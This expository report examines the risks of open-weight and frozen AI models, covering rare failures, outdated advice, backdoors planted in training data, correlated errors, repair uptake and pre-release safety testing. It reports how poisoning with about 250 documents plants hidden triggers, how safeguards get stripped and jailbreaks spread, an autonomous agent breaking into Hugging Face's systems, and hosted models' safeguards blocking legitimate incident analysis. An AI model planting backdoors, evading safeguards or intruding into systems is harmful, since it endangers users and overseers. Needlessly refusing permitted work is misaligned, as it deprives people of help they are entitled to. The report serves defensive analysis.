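The earlier calculations treated a frozen model's error rate, ε, as constant. That is reasonable for rare failures, since heavier use increases the number of decisions but not the error rate. But a changing world and shared weaknesses can raise ε even though the weights stay the same.

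### Rare failures that tests miss

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so their answers to the same question can vary, and checking only one answer can miss a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models that developers had trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

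Llama 3.1 8B is the most-downloaded model of its size, and its users may together send 10,000 similar requests, even if few people would send that many alone. A person with a private copy can also repeat a harmful request with nobody watching, whereas a host might notice a customer doing so. Angell and colleagues found that rephrasing a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer a hundredfold or more.

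*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) argues that some failures are almost impossible to observe in testing but will occur regularly once the public uses a model. Developers cannot run billions of tests, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict the worst failures from a small number of tests.

Jones and colleagues start from the elicitation probability of each request, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a request throughout a test even if the request has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so the researchers study how the highest probability rises as people send more requests.

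They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximum values, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To predict the worst of n requests, they find the score at which S(ψ) is 1/n and convert it back into a probability. Suppose they estimate from the test an elicitation probability of 1 in a million for the worst of 100 requests and 1 in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. The fitted line then gives about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

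To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They then used small samples of these requests to forecast the results for larger ones on four Anthropic models. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was about 50-fold, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve. A forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

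These results are encouraging, but they cover deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Forecasting from 1,000 requests to the 26 billion decisions in the earlier example would mean extrapolating to a deployment 26 million times larger. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but they did not test this.

The small and large samples also came from the same source. But in real use, people send new kinds of requests, and attackers adapt theirs to what works. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that such changes can make catastrophic failures much more common.

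Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast as real requests come in. A host can do this, but the developer of a downloaded model doesn't see the requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make forecasts more reliable before deployment by training agents so that their worst failures are easier to predict from a small test.

### Models that age

An early study of how models age, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), used small statistical models rather than language models. The researchers trained four standard types on 32 datasets about weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. Each model learned from one year of data and then made predictions for later dates. Prediction quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

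Vela and colleagues chose data without sudden changes, so an operator watching the data would have had little warning of a failure. On one weather dataset, a neural network made accurate predictions for a year and then deteriorated abruptly, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. A year of good results is therefore weak evidence that a frozen model will keep working.

The 91% figure measures how often quality declined, not by how much, and it can't be applied to language models. Much of what they do, such as correcting grammar, depends on things that change slowly. Ageing is easier to see in programming, because software libraries (collections of ready-made code) change often and their developers record each change.

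*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on deprecated functions, which library developers advise programmers to stop using and plan to remove. The models had to continue 28,125 pieces of unfinished Python code. They usually suggested neither the deprecated function nor its replacement. When they suggested one of the two, it was the deprecated function in 25% to 38% of cases.

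The models chose the deprecated function in 70% to 90% of cases when the surrounding code came from an outdated program, but in only 9% to 18% when it came from an up-to-date one. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that newer systems also follow flawed code when they add to it, even though they can recognise security flaws when they review code. An organisation that keeps an old model alongside old software may therefore get more outdated code than it would expect from tests on new projects.

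### A library that becomes unsafe

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model wrote working code that used version 41.0.3 of "cryptography", a Python library for encrypting data. That version installs without error but has seven publicly known vulnerabilities.

Suppose a coding model finished training when version 41.0.3 of a library was new and had no known flaws. When users ask which version to install, the model recommends 41.0.3, and at first this is correct. Some months later, researchers report a vulnerability and the library's maintainers publish a repaired version. From then on, an aligned system would recommend the repaired version, but the frozen model still recommends 41.0.3. Its error rate on these requests has risen from zero to 100%, although neither the model nor the requests have changed.

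If the model receives 500 such requests a day, it gives 365,000 unsafe recommendations over the next two years.

A model's advice is often already outdated when the model is released. Wang, Wu and colleagues gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks and asked them to note a version beside each library. The models listed a version with a known vulnerability in 37% to 56% of the tasks, depending on the model. All the tasks used libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, so the share in ordinary programming is probably lower.

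Between 72% and 91% of the vulnerabilities were public before the model's training data ended. The models tended to name versions 9 to 31 months older than the end of that data, probably because established versions appear more often in their training text. The other 9% to 28% of the vulnerabilities became public after the training data ended. The models were all fairly new, and this share is likely to grow for a model that people use for years.

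Tools around a model can prevent much of this ageing. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested two current coding agents and found that Claude Opus 5.5 specified an outdated software version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. An outdated version is not necessarily unsafe, and the agents sometimes chose one on purpose for compatibility with other software. For GitHub Actions, a service that automates software tasks, both agents wrote versions from memory and specified an outdated one in every run. For Python packages, they mostly used installation tools that look up the latest version, and they never specified an outdated one.

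Sharma and colleagues then added a program that checks each version against the library's official register and rejects outdated ones. When the agent first wrote an outdated version, it ended with the latest one in 93% of runs with Opus and 96% with DeepSeek. Instructions alone are less reliable. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that asking models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, while giving them specific versions to use helped considerably.

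An operator can therefore correct this kind of error without changing the weights, as long as the tools around the model have current information. On a disconnected network, someone has to bring in new lists of safe versions, or the tools will become outdated along with the model.

### Weaknesses that people share

When someone finds a way round a frozen model's safeguards, the method keeps working on every copy whose operator has not added a defence. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 described earlier remained vulnerable to a popular jailbreak for as long as the model was available to customers, although OpenAI could at least have filtered their requests.

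An operator who wants to misuse an open-weight model rarely needs a hidden weakness, because they can remove its safeguards. Weaknesses shared by every copy matter more to honest operators, such as a shop that uses an old model to answer customers. An attacker can practise on a private copy and approach the shop only after finding something that works, so the shop's records would show none of the failed attempts that might have served as a warning.

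Known weaknesses also accumulate. Suppose people find a new weakness every two months. If a host fixes each one within two weeks, its model has a known, unfixed weakness at most about a quarter of the time. A frozen model with no added defences has 12 known weaknesses after two years, and an attacker needs only one that suits their purpose.

Publicizing a weakness also helps defenders, because an operator who hears about it can add a filter or stop using the model for sensitive work. But attackers search for reports of weaknesses, while an operator whose system seems to work may have no reason to look for them.

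### Flaws planted in the training data

Somebody may have added some of a model's weaknesses deliberately. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker can create one by publishing documents that a developer later collects as training data.

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that it takes few documents to plant a hidden trigger in a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models learned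 from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack. If an attacker instead needs a roughly constant number of poisoned documents, large models may be easier targets, because developers collect more text for them and attackers have more places to plant those documents.

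The experiments do not show that any popular model has a backdoor. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors during fine-tuning, and the resulting models complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present but otherwise behaved normally.

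Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues would miss it for the same reason. If someone discovers the trigger years later, a host can block the trigger or replace the model. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a warning, which would also reveal the trigger to attackers.

A modified model may also contain a backdoor that the original doesn't have. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass between many people, which creates more opportunities for any one of them to introduce a backdoor.

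### Why identical copies fail together

A low-stakes argument is strongest when a deployment makes many small, independent errors. Suppose 10,000 copies each make one decision a day with a 1% chance of error, for an average of 100 errors a day. If the errors are independent, the daily total will nearly always be between 70 and 130. If the copies always fail together, there are no errors on 99 days out of 100 and 10,000 on the remaining day.

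The expected number of errors, εN, is the same in both cases. Staff who can repair 200 errors a day would easily keep up with the independent errors, but would need 50 days to repair those from the shared failure. The shared failure also leaves no time to learn from the first mistake before the others happen.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often copies of one model make the same mistakes. They had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between two copies' errors, r, was 0.70, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean that they always failed together. The number of independent forecasters that N copies are worth is

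N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

Ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and a thousand would still be worth only about 1.4. The group was right 68% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70%. An operator who uses several copies of a model to check each other's work may therefore gain very little.

The copies in this experiment all answered the same questions, and questions about misconceptions may produce unusually similar errors. If one copy sorts letters while another writes code, a mistake by the first is much weaker evidence that the second will make one. In ordinary use, many errors may be nearly independent because the inputs differ and the models sample words at random.

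Errors in different copies of a model stop being independent when the same change affects many copies at once. A newly reported vulnerability in a library makes every copy's advice about that library wrong on the same day. A published jailbreak or backdoor trigger exposes every undefended copy. An operator who has seen only scattered errors for years therefore has little evidence about how large a shared failure could be.

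Using different models helps, but perhaps not much. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between models from four families, which made ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested ten models, and at least nine recommended the same vulnerable version of "requests", a popular library for fetching web pages.

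*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such estimates depend heavily on how an analyst expects independent models to behave, and can almost disappear under a different assumption. For example, even unrelated forecasters tend to get the same very hard questions wrong. This is a good reason to doubt precise figures for different models. The case for shared failures is stronger for identical copies, because they have the same weights and therefore the same flaws.

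### Do old models become relatively harmless?

A frozen model may become less dangerous relative to newer models and defenses, even if it acquires new failures. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so attackers soon have better options than any particular old model. Defenders also get better tools, and Trišović's results suggest that use of most models declines.

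This argument is persuasive when the danger is that a model gives attackers an ability they would otherwise lack. Suppose an old model can find certain flaws in software. Once defenders have used newer models to find and repair the same flaws, the old model is of little use to attackers. But the repairs protect only those who install them, so a hospital that still runs the unrepaired software remains exposed.

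An attacker also has to consider the restrictions on each model. The best hosted models have safeguards, and their hosts can close a customer's account. An old open-weight model without safeguards may be less capable but more useful for crime, so it should be compared with the best model available without restrictions.

Newer models do little to reduce some of the harms that older models cause. Many image generators have surpassed Stable Diffusion 1.5 since its release in 2022, but that does not help someone whose likeness appears in an abusive image made with one of its derivatives. The old model may account for a smaller share of all harm because newer models cause more.

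The argument also fails for ordinary errors. If a lender's old model rates applicants from one town too low, a fairer model does not help them until the lender adopts it.

An old model can become more dangerous as other models improve. Jones and colleagues used a language model to write their test requests, and attackers with better models could presumably search old ones for weaknesses more easily. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also notes that a change in a model's surroundings can greatly alter its risk even if its abilities stay the same. Suppose that in 2024 a company used a model only to draft replies to customers, and a person checked each one. If the company later lets the same model send the replies and issue refunds by itself, the error rate may not change, but the stake per decision, ρ, rises from a few minutes of an employee's time to the largest refund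 the model can issue.

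## Who can correct an open-weight model when its developer cannot?

Whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model can usually correct that copy, so an operator who learns of a new failure in an old model does not have to wait for its developer. Nobody can correct every copy, however, because nobody knows where they all are.

An insurer that runs one copy of an open-weight model can keep its own deployment low-stakes by retraining that copy regularly, but the model's developer can't promise the same for every copy, because that depends on what thousands of other users do.

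### Repairs without the developer

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that refused to answer questions on certain topics. Microsoft retrained it on 110,000 safety examples and about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases, then published the new weights. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the retrained model answers most of the questions that the original blocked. GitHub offered it to developers from 17 April, less than three months after R1 came out (GitHub, 2025). The AI search company Perplexity had already retrained R1, also without DeepSeek's help, to produce R1-1776, which Microsoft compares with its own model.

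Few operators could do this themselves, because retraining a model as large as R1 takes expertise and expensive hardware. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper repair that leaves the weights unchanged. The patch consists of 50 artificial tokens that the operator's software puts in front of every request. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the researchers adjust these numbers until the flawed model answers more like a safer one. They first train the patch to make the flawed model imitate the safer model's answers, and then to make those answers more likely than the flawed model's own.

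The patch for the smallest version of Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters, contains only about 200,000 numbers, so a developer could send it to operators as a small file. The patched models came close to the safer ones in tests for toxic language and gender bias, while a written instruction to give safe or unbiased answers made little difference. But an operator who never loads the file still has the flawed model, and one who has loaded it can easily remove it.

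### Why derivatives need their own repairs

Repairing the original model does not repair its existing derivatives, so someone has to repair each of those separately. A derivative made later starts from the repaired weights, but fine-tuning can undo the repair.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested this with edits, small changes to the weights that change what a model says about particular facts. They edited several language models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated questions. After they made 1,000 edits to Llama 2, 93% of the tests of those edits succeeded. The success rate fell to 50% when they fine-tuned the model with a small adapter, and to 24% when they instead fine-tuned all of its weights. With an older model, GPT-J, and a different editing method, full fine-tuning left nearly all of the 1,000 edits intact. *Retention analysis of edited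 knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also reports that unrelated fine-tuning can undo edits, and that the damage depends on the editing method and the new task.

These studies concern facts, so their percentages may not apply to safety repairs. But safety training can also wear off. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared Meta's instruction-trained Llama 3.2 1B with eight related models, most of them public fine-tunes. Seven of the eight scored lower on safety, and the average drop across all eight was 4.9 points.

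Han and Takahashi then made a single patch for the whole family. They compared the original model's internal activity on different kinds of request to find a direction associated with safe behaviour, and turned it into a small weight update that an operator can attach to any of the related models. The patch raised the related models' average safety score by 8.5 points, to above the original's level, but barely changed their general ability, which had fallen by 9.5 points. On an average of safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests and general ability, the patch closed about 55% of the gap between these models and the original.

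In a second family, based on Qwen3 1.7B, the patch closed only about 36% of the gap, and gains in safety came with larger losses in the other abilities. A shared patch therefore makes derivatives much easier to repair, but the repair is incomplete and somebody still has to attach the patch to each one.

### Hosts, repositories and software makers

Many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them. The host can filter or replace a model for all its customers at once, but it can also stop offering a repaired version. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* shows that no provider on that service has offered Microsoft's repaired version of R1 since 12 December 2025, about eight months after GitHub made it available. Anyone who still wants it has to run it themselves or find another host.

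A repository such as Hugging Face can delete a flawed model or post a warning. Deletion does not stop existing copies from running, as the takedown cases showed. A warning may help people who read the model's page, but not those whose programs download the files automatically. If the developer uploads repaired files under the old name, programs that fetch the newest version each time they start will install the repair without anyone having to decide, but programs pinned to an exact revision will continue to use the old files.

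An attacker who broke into a repository could use it to spread a tampered model. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agent tampered with public models.

The makers of software for running models can also help. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Ollama's developers make out-of-date versions more visible to users. The developers could also add a warning that appears when someone loads a model with a known flaw, but only operators who upgraded Ollama would see it. Xu and colleagues scanned the internet daily for exposed Ollama servers for a year, until February 2026, and the most common version they found dated from 2024.

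Cloud companies may be able to reach more of these operators. Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of the observations in the scan. Xu and colleagues suggest that such companies look for exposed servers and notify the customers responsible. An exposed server lists its models for anyone who queries it, so a cloud company could identify customers who have a particular flawed model.

Exposed servers also accept commands to download and delete models, so a stranger could replace a flawed copy with a repaired one. Doing so without permission would be illegal in many countries. An attacker could use the same access to install a worse model.

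### Does openness make correction easier?

Supporters of open weights say that openness helps people find and repair faults. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that auditors with the weights can look for concealed failures, such as a tendency to plant backdoors in code, before anyone relies on the model. Specialists can adapt the model to their own field, which they know better than the developer does. Users can also keep repairing an open-weight model after its developer has lost interest, while customers of a hosted model depend on its host.

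Hugging Face's response to the July break-in supports part of this argument. Its staff first tried to use hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. Hugging Face distributes open models, so it has an interest in telling this story. Still, the hosted models' safeguards were too broad for this purpose, and Hugging Face could not correct that flaw.

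Z.AI, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Although Z.AI has a commercial interest in open weights, the two organisations concede that fixes work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them. They also accept that openness does not automatically lead to repairs, because people need the skills and coordination to act on the flaws they find.

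Openness therefore does more to make repairs available than to ensure that operators install them. Some models may also get fewer repairs than others. Large companies retrained R1, a famous model, but an obscure derivative with a few hundred users may have nobody looking for its faults.

### How quickly do operators install fixes?

There is little evidence on how many operators install a repaired model, but good evidence on how quickly people install security updates for other software.

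The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a list of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) uses records from the security company Qualys to show that 35% of cases in 2025 were still open 28 days after the agency listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% of cases had no prospect of being closed soon. CyberScoop reports a related Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations, which fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025 and took a median of 43 days to do so.

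Abbasi attributes the slower repairs to a growing workload rather than less effort. The number of cases grew from 69 million to 527 million in four years, and organisations closed more of them in 2025 than ever. Qualys sells tools for this work, so it benefits from the conclusion that manual repairs can't keep up, but the figures fit Verizon's.

People can keep downloading vulnerable software for years after a flaw is disclosed, as happened with Log4Shell. This severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used program for recording what other software does, became public in December 2021. Sonatype, which sells software security tools, found that 40% of Log4j downloads in 2022 were of vulnerable versions. SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* gives a later figure of 13%. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports roughly 13% for 2025, or about 40 million downloads,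 so the decline seems to have stalled.

Many of these downloads, like those of old models, probably come from automated tests, so they are a poor measure of how many vulnerable systems are in use. But they do show that many developers have never changed the version their software requests. Sonatype attributes this mostly to habit. It says developers stop checking a component once their software works, and many don't know that another component has brought in Log4j.

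The Ollama scan is closer to the open-weight case because it covers people who run such models themselves. For each of five Ollama updates that fixed security flaws, Xu and colleagues tracked the internet addresses that still had an older version when tracking began. By the end of the study, only 0.43% to 2.90% of these addresses had upgraded, depending on the fix, and 30% to 65% had disappeared. Even among those that still reported a version, at most about 8% had upgraded.

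These figures probably understate how many people upgraded. Someone who replaces an old cloud machine may get a new address, which the scan would count as one server disappearing and another appearing. Operators of exposed servers are also likely to be less careful than most, while Qualys' records come from organisations that use a professional service to find flaws. Most operators of open-weight models probably fall between these two groups.

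The share of exposed servers running an outdated version can fall even if almost nobody upgrades. For one of the five fixes, it fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mainly because new servers appeared with newer versions and old ones disappeared. This is comparable to people moving to newer models. But for each fix, between 882 and 1,796 new addresses appeared already running an outdated version.

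Operators also have to keep upgrading. Another Ollama flaw became public on 25 February 2026, twelve days after the scan ended. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) lists all versions before 0.17.1 as affected, so an operator who had upgraded to 0.12.4, which included all five earlier fixes, had to upgrade again.

### How the uncorrected share comes to dominate

Suppose a flaw causes 100 errors a day across all copies of a model, and total use stays constant. Thirty days after the flaw is discovered, the operators responsible for 80% of use install a repair that removes it. Those responsible for the other 20% never install the repair.

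| Time since discovery | Errors from copies that operators repair on day 30 | Errors from copies never repaired | Never-repaired share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2,400 | 600 | 20% |
| 120 days | 2,400 | 2,400 | 50% |
| 1 year | 2,400 | 7,300 | 75% |
| 5 years | 2,400 | 36,500 | 94% |

After the first month, all new errors come from the copies that nobody repairs. If the other operators received the repair in one day instead of 30, the five-year total would fall from 38,900 errors to about 36,600, or by 6%. Raising uptake from 80% to 90%, with the same 30-day delay, would reduce the total to about 21,000, or by 46%. Persuading reluctant operators to install the repair is therefore more valuable than delivering it faster when a model stays in use for years.

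The difference is smaller if people abandon the model. If use halves every 180 days, as in the earlier examples, the flaw causes about 7,500 errors after its discovery, and copies that are never repaired account for 70% of them. This assumes that both groups abandon the model at the same rate. Operators who ignore repairs may also be slow to move to newer models, which would increase their share of the errors.

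### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A security update is easier to check than a repaired model. The programmers who fixed Log4Shell could find the faulty code, change it and test whether the attack still worked. Xu and colleagues could tell from a version number whether a server had a particular fix. But a model has no single faulty line, and retraining changes many weights at once, so it may also change the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. Testers can show that a repaired model no longer fails on the examples they tried, but a rephrased request may still produce the same failure.

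A careful operator therefore has a better reason to delay a model repair than a security update.

Operators may also have less to gain from repairing a model than from patching Log4Shell. Log4Shell gave operators a strong reason to act because it let attackers take over their own systems. The lender in the earlier example, whose model is unfair to one town, may lose little money and never notice the problem. If the people harmed cannot pressure the lender, uptake of a fix could be lower than it was for Log4j.

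Model corrections could spread faster than software patches because people often switch to a newer model for its greater capability, while few developers are eager for a new version of Log4j. But this helps only if the newer model does not share the flaw, and operators have little reason to switch if their current model already does its job well enough. For repairs to a model that otherwise works, the software figures are therefore more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic.

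### Careless and unwilling operators

A careless operator would accept a repair but hasn't heard of the flaw or keeps putting off the work. Automatic updates, clear instructions and messages from a cloud company can lead more of these operators to install the repair. Other honest operators may refuse a repair for good reasons. For example, a researcher repeating an old experiment needs the original model, but can keep it away from the public.

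People who misuse a model are a different case because they don't want the repair. Someone who uses a model to write fraudulent messages benefits from its willingness to do so. They can turn off automatic updates, and if they read that a new version refuses such requests, they know which version to keep. If a repair comes as a separate filter or patch, they can remove it. Han and Takahashi do not claim that their patch would withstand an attacker who has the weights. They also warn that publishing such patches is risky, since other researchers have used similar directions to weaken a model's refusals.

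Anyone who can correct a copy of a model can also decide what counts as a flaw. Microsoft retrained R1 to answer questions that DeepSeek had presumably meant it to refuse. Someone who wants to misuse a model can likewise treat any safeguard as a flaw to remove. They may not need technical skill, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download, as Concordia AI and Z.AI point out.

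As with takedowns, a repair can be accepted by 99% of operators and still prevent none of the fraud, if all the fraudsters are among the 1% who refuse it. Many careless operators slowly lose their old copies as they replace their machines, but this may not help much against misusers, who have a reason to move the old model to each new machine.

Anyone who wants to limit deliberate misuse therefore has to act outside the model. A cloud company can close a misuser's account, but that doesn't stop someone who runs the model on their own machine. The AI Frontiers commentary also mentions banks that block suspicious transactions, social media platforms that moderate content, and companies that control the materials for dangerous weapons. These measures can work without anyone finding or correcting the copy of the model, but they have to stop each attempt separately for as long as people keep using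 that copy.

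## What can be done before an irreversible release?

An open-weight model is easiest to correct before its developer publishes it, because the developer still controls the only copy. A repair made then reaches every later copy. In the earlier example of operators who never install a repair, a flaw caused about 38,900 errors in the five years after its discovery, all of which the developer would have prevented by fixing it before release.

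A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time, but it can't take them back afterwards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, notes that many standard safety measures, such as restricting access, monitoring use and rolling back a release, assume that the developer keeps control. The framework therefore shifts most of the safety work to the period before release, when a developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, try to make its safeguards harder to remove, test what others could modify it to do, and widen access in stages.

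### Filtering the training data

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on text from the web and other sources. Knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, so it may be better to remove hazardous text before training begins.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. A quick search checked every document for suspicious terms, and a slower classifier then examined the flagged documents. They report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

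The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training, but the filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes filtering as more than ten times as effective against such training as defences added later. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks.

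Filtering the training data probably lasts longer because it leaves less to recover. A model that learned a subject and was then trained to withhold it may still have the knowledge in its weights, but a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

However, a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could answer questions about biological threats when the request included a relevant textbook or scientific paper. Many models can now search the web, so a user may not have to find the text. Filtering may still make the model's searches less successful, since people who know little about a subject are usually worse than experts at finding good sources. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

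Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which one million are hazardous. A filter that catches 99% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 2% of the others would remove about 20 million harmless documents and still miss 10,000 hazardous ones. The developer might not discover that the filter was too strict or too loose until the end of an expensive training run.

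The effectiveness of filtering also varies by subject. Casper and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that filtering out a whole field of science can give durable protection, but filtering out a niche topic or a tendency such as toxicity does not. OpenAI's researchers found that the filtering they applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. Computer security is especially difficult because attacking and defending a system require much of the same knowledge.

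A model can also acquire a dangerous skill after pretraining. Z.AI reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from later training. Z.AI trained it to find security flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew faster than the company expected. Filtering the pretraining text might not have prevented this, because the model improved through practice.

A developer could also train a model so that certain abilities sit in separate modules, then leave those modules out of the public release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale.

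### Testing the worst modified version

So far, other people have usually been able to undo training meant to make safeguards durable. A developer therefore has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and has to find out what the model could do without them.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing it in August 2025. OpenAI trained one version, which could use a web browser, on tasks related to biological threats, and another on security competitions in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. It then compared these versions with other open-weight and hosted models.

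The modified versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might increase the biological capabilities available to the public slightly, but not substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is much better evidence than a test of the model as released, because it covers changes that nobody can prevent later. But it can only show that the best methods OpenAI tried didn't produce a more dangerous model. If someone later finds a better method, the same weights will be more dangerous than the test suggested.

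GLM-5.2 shows how large that difference can be. Z.AI published its weights, then produced GLM-5.3 by training the same base model further. In Z.AI's own tests, the score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Few organisations have Z.AI's expertise and hardware, but those that do could in principle have made a similar improvement to GLM-5.2. Anyone testing GLM-5.2 thoroughly for the worst case would therefore have had to predict a score far above its score at release.

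Such tests are rare. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported one before release. They also point out that most research covers only fine-tuning, although people can change a model in many other ways, such as compressing it or merging it with another model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models, so their developers have more reason to run these tests.

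OpenAI also had an interest in a reassuring result, because it wanted to release the model. Outside auditors could reduce this problem if they also had the weights and could modify them. The UK AI Security Institute rates such full-access audits and filtering training data among the most important measures for open-weight models, although it describes its ratings as its researchers' best guesses.

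A worst-case test is designed to find severe dangers. It would probably miss the lender's model that rates applicants from one town slightly too low, because that model can cause harm without anyone modifying it.

### Green, yellow and red zones

After the tests, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Concordia AI and Z.AI propose three zones.

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
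|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have modified | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further safeguards | Restricts access or releases the model in stages |
| Red | The risk is unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release and reassesses the model |

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends a wider safety margin for open-weight models than for hosted ones, so an open-weight model should enter a given risk zone at a lower level of capability. One reason is that a host's filters and account checks don't cover private copies. The developer also has to consider what a skilled organisation could add to the model.

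A developer judges the size of the margin by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model might therefore be in the yellow zone before hospitals improve their computer security and in the green zone afterwards. Concordia AI and Z.AI ask for an overall judgement and give no formula, so two developers could reach different conclusions about the same model. The developer making the judgement will usually have a commercial reason to release the model.

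The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights. Vetted access and hosted filters can make a yellow model tolerable while the developer controls it, but publishing the weights removes both. To justify full release, the developer would need evidence that the risk had fallen far enough for the model to be green without those measures, and a delay alone doesn't provide that evidence.

If a model is found after release to belong in the red zone, the developer can no longer suspend the release. Concordia AI and Z.AI say that others, such as hosts and repositories, then have to respond.

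### The staged release of GLM-5.3

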